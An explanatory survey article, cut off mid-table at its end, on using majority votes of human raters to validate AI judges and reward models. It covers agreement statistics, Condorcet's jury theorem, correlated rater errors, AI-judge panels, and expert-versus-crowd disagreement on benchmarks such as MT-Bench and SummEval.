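# Agreement with majority human raters as an alignment benchmark, and why it is questioned

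## Using majority human labels to test AI judges and reward models

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. A reward model learns from human preferences to score any answer, and developers use those scores to train another model. Both replace people, who can read only a small fraction of what AI systems write, so developers want evidence that these models judge as people would. To test this, researchers usually ask several people to judge the same outputs as the model, treat the majority verdict as correct, and count how often the model reaches the same verdict. Many take a high rate of agreement as a sign that the model is aligned with people, meaning that it favours the answers people would want it to favour. How far agreement supports that conclusion is disputed.

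### One item, from prompt to score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot: "I have £2,000 saved and I owe £2,000 on a credit card at 24%. Should I invest my savings?" Answer A is two sentences long and recommends paying off the card. Answer B is 400 words long, describes several investment funds in a friendly tone, and mentions the debt near the end. A company pays five raters to judge the two answers. Three prefer B and two prefer A.

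The five raters are a panel, and B is the majority label. B is called a gold label because researchers store it as the correct answer for this item, but it could still be wrong. Here the two outvoted raters have a good argument, since hardly any investment reliably earns more than 24% a year.

An AI judge then reads the prompt and both answers and returns "A" or "B". A reward model gives each answer a score, say 1.3 for A and 0.9 for B, and the answer with the higher score counts as its choice. If either model picks A, the researchers mark it wrong, just as they would if all five raters had picked B. They repeat this over a few hundred or a few thousand items, and the simplest agreement score is the share of items on which the model's choice matches the majority label. Items on which the raters disagreed usually count as much toward that score as unanimous ones.

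*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists judges that give marks on a scale, answer yes-or-no questions, choose from several options or compare two answers. The comparison with human labels works in much the same way for all of them.

### Preference labels as training data

Preference labels entered the field as training material. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect records of the form (x, y⁺, y⁻): a prompt, the answer that a rater preferred and the answer that the rater rejected. They fit a reward model to these records, then train a chatbot by trial and error to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. The usual fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

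P(rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of three points gives it 95%. In the savings example, the reward model's scores of 1.3 and 0.9 give about a 60% chance that a rater prefers answer A. Training minimises the average of −log P over the records, which raises the probability of the choices raters made.

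The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 1.3 means nothing by itself. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether raters choose A in about 60% of the pairs where the model predicts a 60% chance of A) and the downstream behaviour it produces. Accuracy on held-out pairs measures agreement with the raters, whose choices serve as gold labels.

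The researchers who developed RLHF knew how noisy those choices were. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four texts, so guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters chose between two options and agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the most common label of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This supports voting, but only to a limited extent, because it measures agreement with the researchers' own opinions of the summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the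 time. A separate group, whom the researchers had hired without a screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

The 2019 researchers also called it "perilous" to use the same raters for training and testing. They wrote that a good result shows that the model has fitted the raters' verdicts, but "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about".

### MT-Bench

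Majority human labels also became a test for AI judges in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued that existing benchmarks, with their short, checkable answers, missed much of what people liked in a chatbot. Human preference was a more direct measure of usefulness but was slow and expensive to collect, so they asked whether a strong language model could predict it.

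Their benchmark, MT-Bench, had 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and each question had a follow-up. Six models answered all of them. The researchers recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, paid them $20 for every 20 questions, and collected about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same pairs. Because AI judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

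With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen rater 85% of the time on the opening questions. Two randomly chosen raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. From this Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 matched human preferences about as well as humans matched one another, and that AI judges "could become a new standard". The rest of their figures are less well known:

| | GPT-4 and one rater | Two raters | GPT-4 and the majority | One rater and the majority |
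|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question, no ties | 85% | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| First question, with ties | 66% | 63% | 67% | 81% |
| Follow-up, no ties | 85% | 82% | 85% | 91% |
| Follow-up, with ties | 66% | 67% | 68% | 83% |

Leaving out ties reduced the comparisons between GPT-4 and raters on the first question from 1,343 to 859, and removed the cases in which either GPT-4 or a rater found the answers hard to separate. When ties are counted, agreement falls to about two in three for GPT-4 and human raters alike.

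A judge's score also depends on whether it is compared with individual raters or with the majority label. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three raters who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees, so human–human agreement is 1/3, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters and scores 2/3. A judge that always sides with the majority can therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. When the researchers scored everyone against the majority label instead, GPT-4 stayed at 85% and the average rater rose to 90%. That comparison favours the human raters, because each rater's own vote helped to make the majority. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reanalysed the 2,400 comparisons in the MT-Bench data and found only 761 with two or more human ratings. The others had at most one rating, so any majority label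 for them would be one person's opinion.

Agreement between GPT-4 and the raters ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% when one model was much stronger, so a benchmark with more uneven pairs would have produced a figure higher than 85% from the same judge. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, they were shown its reasoning. They called it reasonable in 75% of those cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

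### What researchers report now

AI judges have since become routine. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. The share using an AI judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when it overtook the share using human evaluation. Of the 679 papers with an AI judge, 254 (37%) compared its verdicts with human ones.

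Researchers who compare an AI judge with human labels often infer alignment from agreement in a single sentence. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, people labelled 300 answers as correct or incorrect and settled disagreements by majority vote. The AI judge matched 92.67% of the labels, which the paper describes as "indicating reliable alignment with human judgment". Other researchers, like Zheng and colleagues, compare the judge's agreement with people to the agreement among people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled 135 examples. The judge's agreement with their combined label fell within the range of agreement between pairs of experts, and the researchers took this as support for using the judge on the whole benchmark.

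Researchers also test reward models against human votes, and the results vary more widely. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models in four domains, after discarding every pair that people called a tie, and found accuracies from 57% (a public model on coding) to 88% (a proprietary one on maths). Some benchmarks don't use votes. Among those that *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) covers, PPE Preference has 16,038 human preference pairs, while JudgeBench has 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. A reward model can do well on one kind of benchmark and badly on the other.

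### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match. It is easy to understand but easily inflated, because two careless raters will still match on some items, and on most items if one label dominates.

Take 100 chatbot answers that a panel has sorted into safe and unsafe. The majority label is "safe" for 95 of them and "unsafe" for 5. An AI judge also calls 95 safe and 5 unsafe, but picks a different five:

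| | Majority: safe | Majority: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: safe | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Judge: unsafe | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Percent agreement is 90%. The judge has nevertheless missed every unsafe answer. Cohen's kappa brings this out by subtracting the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the panel labelled independently, each using every label as often as it actually did. In the example, pₑ = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, so this judge does slightly worse than chance. A program that labelled everything "safe" would reach 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.

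Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement: α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can count a gap between ratings of 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. For the table above, alpha is also about −0.05.

Data this lopsided are common in practice. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines AI validators that look for faulty items in BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The validators matched the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly above a panel of five people. But a panel of AI validators flagged only 1.7% of the pairs, while 5.5% were faulty, so it missed at least two thirds of the faulty pairs.

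The choice of statistic can also decide whether a judge passes. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, required agreement of at least 0.7 but did not name a statistic. All four AI judges passed on percent agreement, but only one passed on kappa. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues had AI judges mark answers to trivia questions, a task on which people agreed almost perfectly. Judges with over 90% agreement could still put a model's overall score more than 10 points away from the human figure. Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa, indicated such errors much more reliably.

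Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on the mix of labels as well as on the judge. A judge that errs on 5% of safe answers and 5% of unsafe ones would have a kappa of 0.90 on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 0.63 on a set with 95% safe answers. The customary descriptions of kappa values, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, are conventions without evidence behind them, and this judge would get a different description on each test set.

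For comparisons between two answers, the distortion is smaller if researchers shuffle the order. The verdicts then split roughly evenly between first and second, so pₑ is about 0.5 and kappa is close to twice the percent agreement minus one. The 85% and 81% from MT-Bench therefore become about 0.70 and 0.62. Ties lower the figures further. Haldar and Hockenmaier, who kept ties, found an alpha of 0.478 among the human raters and an accuracy of 0.827. Part of that gap probably arises because they measured accuracy against the majority vote. Scoring against a majority also inflates AI systems' scores. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the average alpha between AI models and people rose by 0.08 when researchers replaced individual raters with the majority of three.

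### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics compare labels with other labels. Applied to a panel, they measure its reliability, which is how consistent its labels are with one another or on repetition. Validity, a separate property, is whether the labels measure the quality they are meant to measure. If all five raters in the savings example had preferred B because it was longer and warmer, the panel would have been perfectly reliable on that item, but its label would still have been wrong as a measure of sound financial advice.

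Researchers can make human labels more reliable by clarifying the instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, three expert raters judged each example, and the researchers rewrote the instructions after several pilot rounds. Unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. The clearer instructions may well have made the labels more accurate too, but unanimity would also have risen if they had merely taught the raters a shared rule of thumb. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a standard independent of the panel's vote, such as a proof check or a later outcome. Reliability also depends on whether raters give the same answer when they see an item twice, but this mostly goes unmeasured. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no existing benchmark data on how often they do.

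### From agreement to alignment

The step from "this judge agrees with the majority of raters" to "this judge is aligned with people" is an argument with unstated parts. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. The raters' labels measure the quality that matters.
2. Voting turns those labels into one right label for each item.
3. A higher agreement score means a better judge or reward model.
4. What holds for work that people can judge also holds for work that they cannot.

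Each premise can fail while the others hold. The first fails for the savings question if the raters rewarded length and the developer wanted good advice. The second fails if the two outvoted raters were right, and it fails in a different way on questions with no single right answer, such as which of two poems is better. The third fails if a judge rises from 85% to 88% by learning to repeat the raters' mistakes. Errors in the gold labels also create a noise ceiling, which is the highest score even a flawless judge could be expected to get. The fourth premise matters most in plans to use AI judges on long proofs or large bodies of code, because few raters could check those as they can check the savings answer with a calculator.

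People have sensible reasons to rely on agreement scores. The systems exist to serve people, so it is natural to let those people judge which answer served them better. A developer who overruled them would need some other basis for calling an answer good, and counting each vote equally seems a fair way to settle differences. Votes also cost less than the alternatives. Chatbot Arena, the public website that Zheng and colleagues ran alongside MT-Bench, gathered about 30,000 votes from unpaid visitors in its first month, and a few hundred labels are enough to check a judge. The researchers published the MT-Bench votes, so outsiders such as Haldar and Hockenmaier could recompute the results.

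The remaining reason is that developers should not grade themselves. A company that defines a good answer itself, and then trains a judge to apply that definition, can report success whatever its users think. Outside raters make that harder, though the developer still influences the result by writing the raters' instructions, selecting the prompts and deciding what to do with ties.

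## When a majority vote corrects mistakes and when it repeats them

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that remains the standard explanation of how a group can be more accurate than its members. It gives good grounds for trusting the majority label of several raters under certain conditions. The same arithmetic shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater when those conditions fail.

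### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a majority vote between two options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, it has three conditions:

1. One option is correct, whatever the voters think.
2. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and p is above 1/2.
3. The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

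If all three hold, the majority's accuracy rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. For an odd number n of voters,

P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right.

Suppose each of the five raters in the savings example has a 0.7 chance of seeing that answer A gives the better advice. Exactly three of them see it with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309, four with probability 0.360 and all five with probability 0.168. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.837, well above a single rater's 0.7. Now suppose B's length and friendly tone reduce each rater's chance of choosing A to 0.4. The majority's chance of choosing A falls to 0.317, and adding more raters would lower it further.

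The theorem doesn't help with the question of which of two poems is better, unless one of them really is. Even where a right answer exists, raters are rarely equally good on every item. Imagine a panel whose members are right 80% of the time on most items but only 30% of the time on the fifth of items that are misleading. Their average accuracy is still 0.7, yet voting helps them much less:

| Chance that each rater is right | One rater | Five raters | 25 raters |
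|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every item | 0.700 | 0.837 | 0.983 |
| 0.4 on every item | 0.400 | 0.317 | 0.154 |
| 0.8 on 80% of items, 0.3 on the other 20% | 0.700 | 0.786 | 0.803 |

On the mixed items, adding raters makes the panel almost certain to be right about the ordinary ones and wrong about the misleading ones, so accuracy stalls at about 80%. Dietrich (2008) argued that this problem is general, and that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions about voters: that they are right more often than not, and that their errors are independent. When we average over many items, the first assumption is plausible, but errors cluster on the misleading items. For a single item, independence is more plausible, but most people may get that item wrong.

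*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides rough evidence on whether real raters make independent errors. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' errors had been independent, agreement would have risen to 81%. Shared errors among the raters probably explain some of the shortfall, and mistakes by the researchers may also contribute.

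### Correlated errors and effective votes

Statisticians express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of votes. Record each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the average correlation between two raters' records across items. If errors are independent, r is 0; if the raters always go wrong together, r is 1. With n raters, the random variation in the share of correct votes is as large as it would be with

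n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters. Five raters with r = 0.3 therefore count as 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3. A hundred such raters count as about 3.3, and no panel with that correlation can do better, because the formula levels off at 1/r.

The correlation can arise even if the raters never meet. In the mixed panel above, each rater judges every item separately, but they tend to make mistakes on the same misleading items. This alone produces a correlation of 0.19, which makes the five raters equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones.

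The formula describes how much random variation cancels out when votes are combined. It doesn't give the accuracy of the majority, and a large effective number of votes doesn't protect against a bias that every rater shares.

### Why human raters make the same mistakes

A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their votes can still share causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts, or a hot and noisy room. For a panel of raters, the most obvious shared cause is their instructions. If a company tells its raters to reward thoroughness, all five are more likely to prefer the 400-word answer about investment funds.

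Raters may also share a misconception. If they have always heard that sensible savers invest, they could all choose B for that reason, even if they rate carefully. Experts and lay raters sometimes differ systematically in such beliefs. A shared preference for answers that agree with the user would also lead raters to make similar mistakes.

It is harder to say whether a majority vote corrects or repeats the mistakes caused by low pay and fatigue. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the conditions of data workers in the United States. Tired or hurried raters may answer at random, and a majority vote corrects for that fairly well. If two of five raters choose between two answers at random and the other three are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the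 time. The three careful raters alone would reach 78%, so it is still worth finding the random raters. There can be many of them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, citing inattentiveness and poor quality. Hurried raters do more damage if they all use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer.

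Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a more specific shared cause. They suggest that raters who work under sustained stress, or read distressing material for long periods, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Their paper offers a framework for auditing this bias but does not measure it. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers is limited.

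In their model of how such a bias would spread, a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in the altered state, which raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The overall chance then rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a 50% chance becomes 53%. Collecting more labels would measure this bias more precisely but would not remove it. A majority vote would enlarge it. If five raters each choose the comforting answer with probability 0.53, independently of one another, the majority chooses it about 56% of the time.

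Correlation among raters would add a further problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an illustration with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, for which the formula gives about 48 effective raters. The 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters. Testing the paper's predictions could supply some of the missing evidence. One prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content, but only companies with records on individual raters could test it.

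### Raters who consult a chatbot

Raters who ask the same chatbot for help share its mistakes. Suppose each of five raters, working independently, would be right 70% of the time, and so would the chatbot. If two raters copy the chatbot, the majority's accuracy drops from 84% to 78%, the same as if those two had not voted. If three copy it, its answer always wins the vote, and the panel is right 70% of the time. An AI judge built on that chatbot would agree with the majority label on every item, including those the chatbot gets wrong.

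Some raters use AI for their work despite explicit bans. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs over it. One had used AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that it forbids the use of language models and removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These anonymous accounts don't show how common such behavior is.

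*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written responses from online workers. Of 100 with such experience, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses, and 14 of those 44 had seen suspiciously similar text from different workers. The survey cites earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of workers use AI to produce text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found that countermeasures reduced AI use but did not eliminate it. These findings all concern writing. Raters who only choose between A and B may have less reason to cheat, because choosing takes less effort, but cheating would also be harder to detect without a prose style to examine.

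*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for raters who copy a chatbot that needs only the choices. The researcher first asks a chatbot to label the items, then groups the items it labeled A. Two raters who think for themselves should match more often on the same item than on two different items from that group, because the item influences both raters. A rater who copies the chatbot answers A for the whole group, so they match other raters equally often in both comparisons and score about zero.

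To use the method, the researcher needs access to a chatbot that answers much like the one the raters used. In simulations on real data sets, it was good at detecting raters who copied or guessed on some of their items. It offers less protection against raters who form an opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's, and Zhang and colleagues say that catching every strategy may require extensive checks against known answers. The method would also miss a misconception that the raters themselves share, since it would make them agree just as real effort would.

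Raters can also adopt a model's opinions when researchers openly show them its suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 raters, most of whom labelled 20 short excerpts from community conversations. Their main data set had 200 excerpts about life and vaccine decisions during the pandemic, and 20 possible themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some raters worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested themes.

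Majorities of raters who had not seen GPT-4's suggested themes chose 40% of them, while majorities who had seen them chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the page displayed them. The share that all five raters chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against both sets of majority labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong themes and missed ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

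The experiment shows that a panel can become more unanimous, and a model's agreement score can rise by two thirds, without any improvement in the model. The suggestions may have helped some raters notice themes they would have missed, but without an independent standard, the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were better or worse.

### Panels of AI judges

Researchers also combine the votes of several AI judges, often choosing models from different companies in the hope that their mistakes will differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. For each pair of sentences, the judges decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer was the gold label.

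On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. When Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, allowing for some items being harder than others, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On a second data set, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%.

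Even when all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using models from different companies helped little, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same company. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible answers to contested items, since the gold label was a majority vote. Kohli therefore repeated the test on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark with fixed correct answers. Accuracy was much higher, at 92.7%, but the nine judges were still equivalent to only 1.99 independent votes.

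Kohli estimates that ten human raters would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison probably overstates how well the human raters do, because any mistake made by most of the hundred raters became the gold label and was counted as correct.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

An ordinary vote gives careful and careless raters equal influence. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their example came from medicine, where patient records often contain errors.

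The method can start by treating the majority labels as provisionally correct and using them to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the probability of every label, giving more weight to raters who appear accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. In the simplest case, with two labels and equally frequent errors in both directions, a rater with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater can outvote four 60% raters. In the savings example, the two raters who preferred A could win if they had better records on other items.

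Those records depend on the other raters, however. The method assumes that errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and it needs each rater to label enough items to reveal a pattern. If most of the panel rewards length, the method will treat those raters as accurate and give less weight to the others. When Kohli applied it to the nine AI judges, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main data set but rose from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. Reweighting can't recover information that none of the votes contain, and even weights that used the gold labels to estimate each judge's accuracy reached only 72.2% on the main set.

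### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, look for signs that the minority knows something the majority does not. They ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose 65% say yes and expect 85% of people to agree, while the 35% who say no expect 60% to say yes. The average prediction is then 76% for yes and 24% for no. More people said no than predicted, so "no" wins despite losing the vote. This happens because the people who know about Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common, so they expect many others to say yes.

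The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, according to MIT News. It also beat votes weighted by people's confidence. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, it works on a single question and needs no record of anyone's earlier answers.

The method requires somebody in the group to have the relevant knowledge, but Seung said it makes no assumption about who that is, according to PsyPost. The groups in the experiments had 20 to 50 members, according to Nature Asia, whereas a panel of five gives a very rough estimate of popularity.

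A misguided minority can also win if it knows it is a minority. Suppose 10% of raters believe in a quack remedy and correctly expect 10% support, while the other 90% expect only 3%. The average prediction is 3.7%, below the actual 10%, so the remedy is surprisingly popular. The method's guarantee depends on assumptions about how people form answers and predictions, and believers who think everyone else has been fooled violate those assumptions.

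### Items with known answers

Developers can also check raters against items with known answers, such as arithmetic problems or code with a reliable test. In this method, called calibration, each rater's record on the known items determines how much weight their votes get on the rest. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) applied calibration to AI judges and reward models and found that even bad judges can be useful. A judge that is right 30% of the time on two-way choices is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts.

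Li used half of each benchmark to calibrate the panel and the other half to test it. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the calibrated panel of all 174 reward models had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate models. Log loss is higher when a panel gives the right answer a low probability, so this result is about how well the panel's probabilities reflect the right answers. Before calibration, dropping the weak models could improve accuracy.

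Calibration is more powerful than the other two repairs because known answers can reveal a mistake that every rater makes. If all five raters fail a set of debt problems, the developer learns not to trust their majority on debt. But an overall accuracy figure would not be enough. The mixed panel described earlier would score 70% on a representative test, and weights based on that score would not correct its mistakes on misleading items. The developer would need known answers for each kind of item, and would have to recognise which kind a new item was. Li's theory also assumes that judges' errors are independent given the right answer, and Li expects the smallest gains where the judges largely duplicate one another.

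For many tasks developers have no such answers, so some use questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Schroeder and colleagues took their check questions for the pandemic excerpts from items that 13 or 14 of 15 earlier raters had labeled the same way. Such questions are a reasonable way to catch inattentive raters, but a rater who was right when almost everyone else was wrong would also fail them.

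## Expert panels and lay panels

When items have no known answers, a developer can check a panel by giving the same items to a second panel with different training. If each panel is consistent but the two disagree, at least one is not measuring what the developer wanted.

SummEval is a benchmark of 1,600 machine-written summaries, produced by 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (lay raters who find such work online) scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The published data report the two panels' scores separately, so Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, could compare one AI judge with each panel.

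The judge was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model. Narayanan measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. On average, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' scores.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
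|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowd | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts and crowd | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

The human experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, which suggests that the judge wasn't simply too weak to notice something the crowdworkers saw. As the judge was scaled from the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to one 64 times larger, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05.

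Careless crowdworkers can't explain the gap, because each one's scores correlated above 0.6 with the average of the other four. The crowd was also more consistent than the experts at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.41. The experts reached 0.71 only in a second round, when they could see one another's first scores. A developer who chose between the panels by first-round reliability would have chosen the crowd, and an estimate of the noise ceiling would not have indicated a problem with either panel.

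### What the SummEval scores depended on

Narayanan then asked what made each panel's scores go up or down. The measure was η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups of items:

η² = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / Σ (xᵢ − m)²

Here xᵢ is the score of summary i, m is the average of all scores, and m_g is the average of the n_g summaries in group g. The groups can be the 16 systems or the 100 articles. Suppose two systems, X and Y, each summarise a story about a mountain rescue and a story about zoning rules:

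| | Rescue, X | Rescue, Y | Zoning, X | Zoning, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Crowd | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The experts' scores depend entirely on the system, so their η² is 1 by system and 0 by article. The crowd's scores depend entirely on the article, so these values are reversed. Even if every member of each panel gave exactly these scores, making both panels perfectly reliable, the correlation between the panels would still be 0.

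The SummEval panels differed in a similar way, though less clearly. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the quality they were judging. For the crowd it accounted for about 1%, which is what random shuffling would produce. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% by chance. The crowd's ratings therefore contain almost no information about which system writes the best summaries, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

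The crowdworkers largely agreed about individual summaries, yet article and system together explain less than a fifth of the variation in their average scores, and Narayanan found that summary length explains almost none of it. A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of each article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and the differences between articles would remain, but the links to system, length and expert opinion would nearly vanish. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing the published agreement figures within each panel, but that check could not detect such an error because the figures would stay the same. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on SummEval alone.

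The comparison is also limited to one data set, one family of models and one wording of the judge's instructions. The panels received the same instructions, but only the experts had a second round, so expertise may not fully explain the difference. The judge's agreement with the experts does not prove the experts right, since the two could share a bias. Narayanan also warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. The SummEval crowdworkers had passed a screening and earned an average of $12 an hour.

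Few other data sets permit the same test. Narayanan examined 13 that researchers use to validate judges, including MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench, and found that only SummEval supported this comparison item by item. Most of the others lack two identifiable panels that rated the same items. Once a benchmark's creators have merged all the ratings into a single gold label, others cannot tell whether different kinds of raters disagreed.

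### Professional translators and crowdworkers

Machine translation researchers encountered this problem earlier. Their main yearly contest, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), ranks systems by human ratings. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had new raters judge ten translations of each of 1,418 English-to-German and 2,000 Chinese-to-English text segments from the 2020 contest. Humans had written three of the ten German translations and two of the ten English ones.

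Some professional translators marked every error they found. A major error usually cost five points and a minor one a single point. A separate group of professionals gave each segment an overall score from 0 to 6, and so did a group of crowdworkers. The places that the human translations took in each ranking were:

| | Original WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
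|---|---|---|---|---|
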